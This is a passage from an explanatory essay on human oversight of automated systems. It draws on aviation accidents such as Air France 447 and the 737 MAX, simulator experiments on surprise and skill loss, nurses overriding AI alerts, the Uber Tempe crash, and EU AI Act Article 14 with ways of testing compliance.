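Even an attentive operator who expects the failure must be able to do the job herself. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), whose argument Strauch (2017) summarizes. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the ones they could not automate or did not foresee. The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. By then she may not have practised it for months, so that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one".

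Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. Operators learn how a system responds by acting on it and seeing the results, and automation gives them fewer chances to do either. An operator who must act quickly also has to decide with very little information, because checking the state of the plant and thinking about it take time. A single course is therefore not enough to maintain understanding. An operator who passed a test three years ago and has only watched since may have lost some of her knowledge as well as the ability to use it.

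In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested part of this argument by having sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

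Bainbridge seems to have been right about the loss of skill, but it affected these pilots' thinking more than their handling of the controls. This makes skill hard to separate from understanding, because a pilot who cannot tell that an instrument has failed will not know to take over, however well he can fly. The link with mind-wandering is only a correlation in a small group, and pilots who find these tasks hard may differ from the others in other ways.

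Bainbridge recommended that operators sometimes control the system by hand or, if that is impossible, practise in a simulator. But she pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

### A stall that pilots had just practised

Pilots who are surprised because they expected something else may also fail to use a skill they practised only minutes earlier. Surprise is different from startle, which is the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang, and a person can experience either without the other.

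In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots a 20-minute briefing that included stall recovery. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the most important step in recovering is to lower the nose. The pilots then practised eight recoveries in a simulator, four of them from stalls, with feedback from an instructor.

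Each pilot next faced the same stall twice. One time, the researchers told him it would happen as he passed a landmark. The other time, they let him believe the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, and asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale beside the throttles. While he was looking down at the scale, a sudden tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

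| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower it promptly and far enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

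Fourteen pilots met fewer of the standards when the stall surprised them than when they knew it was coming, and none met more, so they can hardly have forgotten the procedure. Landman and colleagues argue that this happened because a person has to recognise the kind of situation he is in before the right procedure comes to mind. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch".

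Pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond when the stall surprised them, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it. Part of this delay must have come from the sickness scale, which had drawn their eyes away from the instruments. All 20 recovered safely both times, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more height when surprised. Many also missed steps when they expected the stall, so the practice had not made them fully proficient. More thorough training might help pilots follow the procedure when surprised, but the experiment did not test this.

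A more recent experiment tried to separate the effects of surprise and startle. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light aircraft through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. The pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle they reported on a five-point scale. Their surprise ratings were not significantly related to response time once the analysis allowed for startle and differences between scenarios.

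Even the difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings therefore corresponds to a delay of only about a fifth of a second, which would rarely cause a crash on its own. But the number task measures how quickly pilots process simple information, not whether they correctly identify the problem, which is what surprise impaired in the stall experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much rethinking. They also found that more experienced pilots slowed down less, which fits the idea that well-practised procedures need less thought under stress. But those pilots were also older, and the study could not establish that experience was the cause.

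### Air France 447

Surprise, lack of practice and a change in the automation's rules all affected the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. At 35,000 feet, at night, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers switched from "normal law", in which they prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

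The co-pilot who took control pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

The other co-pilot had read out the change to alternate law, in which the protection is lost. Nobody can know whether the pilot at the controls took in the callout or remembered what alternate law meant. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, thought that startle helped to explain the pilot's excessive stick movements. It also found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

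Another rule made recovery harder. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again. A pilot who didn't know this rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

The crew therefore probably never formed a correct picture of what the aircraft was doing, so the accident is not a clear case of operators who understood the system and failed anyway. They may have been able to explain alternate law in a classroom but not use that knowledge in flight, like the pilots whose inert knowledge Sarter and Woods described. Even if they had known both rules perfectly, they would still have had to recall them in the first moments of an emergency and fly an aircraft they had not practised handling at that height.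 Their ignorance, lack of practice and lack of time made one another worse, and we cannot tell from one flight how much each contributed.

### Nurses who are tired of alerts

People also override automation for reasons unrelated to their understanding of it. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where software had begun to score patients' risk of getting worse, reorder task lists and prompt nurses about their records. The nurses rated how likely they were to dismiss or change the software's recommendation in eight situations.

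Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because they see too many, was the strongest predictor of nurses' intention to override (standardised coefficient 0.32). A nurse whose alert fatigue was one standard deviation higher had an override intention about a third of a standard deviation higher, with the other factors held constant. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it, also predicted override intention (0.24). The model accounted for 34% of the variation in override intention between nurses.

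Because the survey measured everything at once, it cannot show that fatigue causes overrides. Nurses who already dislike the software may find its alerts more tiring. One item used to measure alert fatigue, "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", is also close to the outcome being predicted. Clej and colleagues did not have access to the hospital's override records, so they measured what nurses intended to do rather than what nurses did.

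A strong intention to override does not necessarily mean poor judgement. In one of the survey's situations, the software flagged a stable patient as high-risk, and a nurse who dismissed that alert may well have been right. Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. The survey can't support that comparison, because it didn't measure how accurate the alerts were or how well the nurses understood them. Only 47 of the 239 nurses had received any formal introduction to the tools, so a lack of understanding may account for some of the variation that the statistical model left unexplained. But if nurses are dismissing alerts without reading them, teaching them how the software calculates a risk score will change little until they have a reason to read the alerts.

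## Should the system be changed or the operator trained?

A hospital whose nurses dismiss alerts without reading them could train the nurses, or it could change the software so that it raises fewer alerts. Airlines, carmakers and regulators face the same choice after many accidents. Sidney Dekker, David Woods, Nancy Leveson and Roel Dobbe all start with the system. Put together, their writings give an argument with four steps:

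- Automation changes people's work instead of just taking over part of it.
- What an operator did before an accident usually made sense, given what he could know at the time.
- Operator error is therefore largely a product of the conditions in which he works.
- To reduce error, organisations should change those conditions and keep designers' and operators' mental models in agreement.

Someone who accepts all four steps may still want operators to learn more about how their equipment works.

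### Automation changes the job

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed deciding, function by function, whether a person or a machine should do the work. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject lists that divide work this way, which engineers nickname "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can "get along together".

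A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control no longer has to keep the distance to the car ahead, but now has to watch the system and notice when it will not slow the car. Someone on automated insulin delivery calculates fewer doses by hand, but now has to work out what the algorithm has already given before adding a dose. A list of what people and machines do well would not include either of these new tasks.

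Cases from all three sectors support this step, but it does not favour redesign over training. People whose job has changed may need to learn the new one, as pilots did when airlines taught them to manage cockpit automation. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) conclude in *How to make automated systems team players* that a design must let users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and redirect it easily when they recognise a need to. Even with a display that shows this, a driver who reads that his car is following no vehicle has to know what that means for how his car will respond to the broken-down car ahead.

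### What could the crew have known?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to let knowledge of the outcome affect one's judgement of earlier decisions. Dobbe, drawing on Dekker, says it leads people to focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what was logical in the circumstances. The bias fits what Dekker calls the "old view" of human error, in which systems are basically safe and people's mistakes cause accidents.

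The crew that crashed at Schiphol probably did not know which altimeter controlled the thrust. Dekker found nothing in their manuals or courses that would have told them, so it is more useful to ask why this information was missing than to call the crew ignorant.

This argument is about blame and doesn't settle what would prevent the next accident. A rule that one crew could not have known may still be worth teaching to later crews. Hindsight also affects how people judge designers. Boeing's 2004 conclusion that pilots had enough warning to deal with this fault looks worse now than it did then. Anyone who excuses the crew because of hindsight bias should therefore make some allowance for the engineers too, although the engineers had months or years to think about the problem and the crew had less than two minutes.

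### Is every error a product of its environment?

Dobbe takes the third step from Leveson's lesson that "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs." He explains that operators depart from written procedures for understandable reasons, such as time pressure, economic incentives or first-hand experience that the designers lack. Investigators can label any such departure an error, which helps explain why they find so many. Others then cite these errors as a reason to replace operators with automation, an argument Dobbe considers invalid.

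Taken literally, Leveson's lesson is hard to test. An operator's environment includes displays, staffing, working hours and procedures, and an investigator who looks for a contributing factor among these will nearly always find one. The environment also includes training, so training operators is one way of changing it. The lesson would be easier to test if investigators asked, for a particular error, which change would have prevented it and at what cost.

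For the fourth step, Dobbe proposes that designers, operators and other people affected by a system regularly compare and update their mental models of it. Designers' models can also be wrong. Boeing, for example, probably did not hear of every false altimeter reading that triggered retard flare, so its engineers may have thought the problem was rarer than it was.

Dobbe names audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as ways to correct such beliefs. People tend not to use a reporting system if it is unclear, if nobody follows up their reports, or if they fear that a report will be used against them. Blaming operators can therefore deprive designers of information they need. Dekker proposes a "just culture", in which an organisation agrees openly on how it will judge mistakes and who will judge them.

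### Designing for the person who steps in

Dobbe passes on three design principles from Leveson. Cases from aviation and medicine show what each would mean in practice:

- Redundant paths: the operator has several ways to act, so a single error cannot stop her from keeping the system safe. Boeing removed one such path on the 737 MAX when it disabled the control-column switch while MCAS was active.
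- Incremental control: the operator has enough time and feedback to act, if possible in small steps. The "Boost" setting on CamAPS FX lets a user ask for more insulin while the algorithm keeps responding to the sensor.
- Error tolerance: the operator can see a reversible mistake before its consequences become unacceptable. If the dexmedetomidine pump had announced its switch from hours to minutes, the trainee doctor could have corrected the units before starting it.

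Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, adds that an intervention should be temporary and that the user should be able to tell when the automation has resumed. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it while children pass, or briefly steer it to keep it off the soil around a tree. The car then continues parking. A clear signal that the automation has resumed would help drivers who forget whether their cruise control is on.

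Herrmann thinks drivers still need to understand the automation even when it has good controls. If the car heads for the tree, he wants the driver to know whether it has a dirty camera or cannot recognise the soil. She can clean the camera, but if the car cannot recognise the soil, she will have to intervene near every tree.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the car failed. She had been watching a television programme on her phone, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

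Dobbe reports that the NTSB identified the driver's role as the probable cause but also found failings at Uber. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its test drivers ineffectively, and lacked adequate ways to deal with their complacency. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture.

More knowledge of the car would probably not have helped the driver much. Her job existed only because the car might fail, so she almost certainly knew that it could. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. Uber could have made inattention less likely, for example by checking drivers' behaviour on video and acting on what it saw. It could also have made one person's inattention less dangerous by keeping a second person in each test car, as it had previously done.

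The crash therefore supports Leveson's lesson, though it does not show that the driver had no choice. Judging how far her environment explains her behaviour would require knowing how often Uber's other test drivers looked at their phones. The job was probably the main reason if many of them did, but her own decision matters more if she was the only one. Dobbe warns that companies typically respond to such crashes with checklists for designers and stricter procedures for operators, and that these measures are not enough to make a system safe and can make it less safe.

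### The case for training

Dekker has also made one of the best arguments for well-informed operators. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it, because nobody can foresee every condition in which people will use a system. Systems mostly function because people adapt to what the designers missed.

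Cook and Woods studied a monitoring system used in heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians connected and labelled the sensor cables, zeroed the sensors and moved the readings they wanted into one window. Without this preparation, the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen, although technicians had to set it up every time.

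Hollnagel and Dekker criticise training that restricts people to a prescribed procedure, because departing from the procedure is sometimes safer in an unusual situation. They see more value in training that extends what people can do, and say Boeing denied 737 MAX pilots this chance by not telling them about MCAS. Operators need some understanding of the equipment to depart from a procedure safely. In the life-support experiment, for instance, they had to know that nitrogen cools the cabin to use it in place of a broken cooler.

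However, instructors cannot foresee every situation either. Training prepares people for unforeseen situations only if it teaches rules they can use to work out what to do, and the PLANT experiment shows that people do not always manage to apply such rules.

Training is also useful because equipment already in service can take a long time to change. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, airlines kept flying the 737 MAX with the original MCAS for more than four months. Telling pilots about the problem was the quickest remedy available then, but the FAA's directive did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The FAA did not clear the modified aircraft to return to service until November 2020.

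Manufacturers can now change some systems much faster, so operators need new training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. The recall was a software update that made Autopilot's visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on its steering, and suspended the steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding. These would be easier to introduce for pilots, who already take regular tests, than for drivers whose cars can be changed quickly by software updates.

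Training may work better if it includes system failures. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting errors later. It also notes that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies.

Training can replace one kind of error with another. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, for example, are air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions. The Army told Patriot crews to use the automatic mode by default and trained them with rote drills. In 2003 Patriots were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. The Navy taught Aegis crews that parts of their system could fail and that people should make the decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian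 airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing.

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, and the Vincennes crew disregarded theirs when it was right. These incidents are a reason to doubt that teaching operators to be more sceptical, or more trusting, will make them better at telling when the automation is wrong. They are few and happened in different wars and under great stress, so they cannot show that training caused either error.

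### How far should pilots be able to override the aircraft?

Airbus and Boeing have made different choices about whether an aircraft's computers can overrule the pilot. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's envelope limits as "hard", because the computers refuse commands that would exceed them. Boeing's limits are "soft", because the aircraft warns pilots but lets them go further if they insist.

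| | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Who prevails at the limit? | The computers | The pilot |
| What is the main risk? | The computers may be wrong, or the protection may be lost | The pilot may be wrong |
| What must the pilot know? | When the protection no longer works | Where the limits are and when to exceed them |
| Which accidents show the danger of not knowing? | Air France 447 | The two 737 MAX crashes |

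Hard limits reduce what a pilot needs to know in normal flight, but they make it more important to notice when the limits disappear. On Air France 447, the computers had switched to alternate law, which removed the stall protection, so pulling back on the stick could stall the aircraft. After the crash, some critics worried that this kind of protection had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their skills.

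The danger on the 737 MAX came from Boeing's departure from its own approach. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, which they could not stop by pulling back on the column. Kahn and colleagues suggest this may have violated Boeing's principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience.

They conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, which supports this conclusion. The records do not show that the approaches are equally safe, because the aircraft differ in many other ways. A hard limit makes most sense when a pilot would almost never be right to exceed it and the sensors that trigger it are very reliable. If a false reading triggers the protection, a pilot who cannot override it may be unable to correct the aircraft.

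### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act combines both remedies. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in medicine, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a research seminar report, explains that the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Private users have no such duty, so the Act does not require a patient at home to oversee her own device.

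According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published proposals on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. They cover human factors and software reliability, and distinguish AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team.

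Under US law, whether software is regulated can depend on whether clinicians can understand its advice. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on those recommendations. In guidance from 2022, since revised, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that clinicians may not have time for such a review in an emergency.

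This test concerns whether clinicians can check the advice, but those who can may still check it poorly. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions, and they compare these with Article 14:

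| What the overseer needs | Closest requirement in Article 14 | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | She can override or stop the system | The Ethiopian crew could not turn the stabiliser by hand |
| Enough knowledge of the situation | She can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The Therac-25 operator could not tell that the patient had received an overdose |
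| Control over her own actions | She remains aware of over-reliance | One driver in the Volvo experiments was asleep when the obstacle appeared |
| Intentions that suit the role | None directly | Perhaps the test driver in Tempe, who was watching her phone |

Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 uneven. It mentions a stop button but does not specify how well an overseer must understand the system's limits, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. Omitting the input could be serious for a blood-pressure controller, because a clinician who understands every dose the controller sets may still not realise that its sensor is reading 20 mmHg too high.

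EDPS adds that a system should have safeguards that prevent it from operating beyond its limits, even when operators know those limits. Ford, for example, restricts hands-free driving to certain highways.

### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether a company has met Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as adequate training for the overseer and a stop button. Or researchers could run an experiment to see whether overseers notice the system's errors and override them.

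Checklists are easy to use, but a company can satisfy one without achieving effective oversight. Volvo's half-hour class would probably have met a requirement to tell drivers about the car's limits, yet 16 of the 60 drivers who took it hit the obstacle. A checklist would record that the class took place, but not what the drivers expected the car to do afterwards.

Experiments measure what matters but need many participants. If overseers miss a share *m* of failures, the chance that they catch all of *n* independent failures is

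*(1 − m)<sup>n</sup>*

With *m* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, this is just under 5%. Researchers would therefore have to see overseers catch 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that overseers miss fewer than one in twenty. A person who sees that many failures will expect the next one, so researchers might need 59 people who each encounter only one.

Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that a new test may be needed after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. European and international bodies are developing standards for oversight. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

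### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think oversight rules protect companies more than the public. Dobbe cites Kak and Green, who argue that human oversight may "rubber stamp" harmful systems. Dobbe also cites Elish, who describes how frontline operators take the blame for failures they had little or no control over. The EDPS warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly if they expect people to catch the errors.

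The Tempe case gives some support to this concern. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019 but charged the test driver in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Operators do not always bear the consequences alone, however. The jury in the Key Largo case held Tesla partly responsible.

The AI Act places duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems, so its text does not shift responsibility to the overseer. In practice, a company could still try to shift it after an accident by producing a signed training record and a photograph of the stop button, then arguing that the overseer should have used the button.

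Sterz and colleagues hold people morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation, and were in control of their own actions. By this standard, a pilot is not responsible for failing to apply a rule that his manuals left out. Several people or organisations can meet these conditions at once. The test driver in Tempe could have watched the road and Uber could have checked that she did, so both may bear responsibility for the crash.
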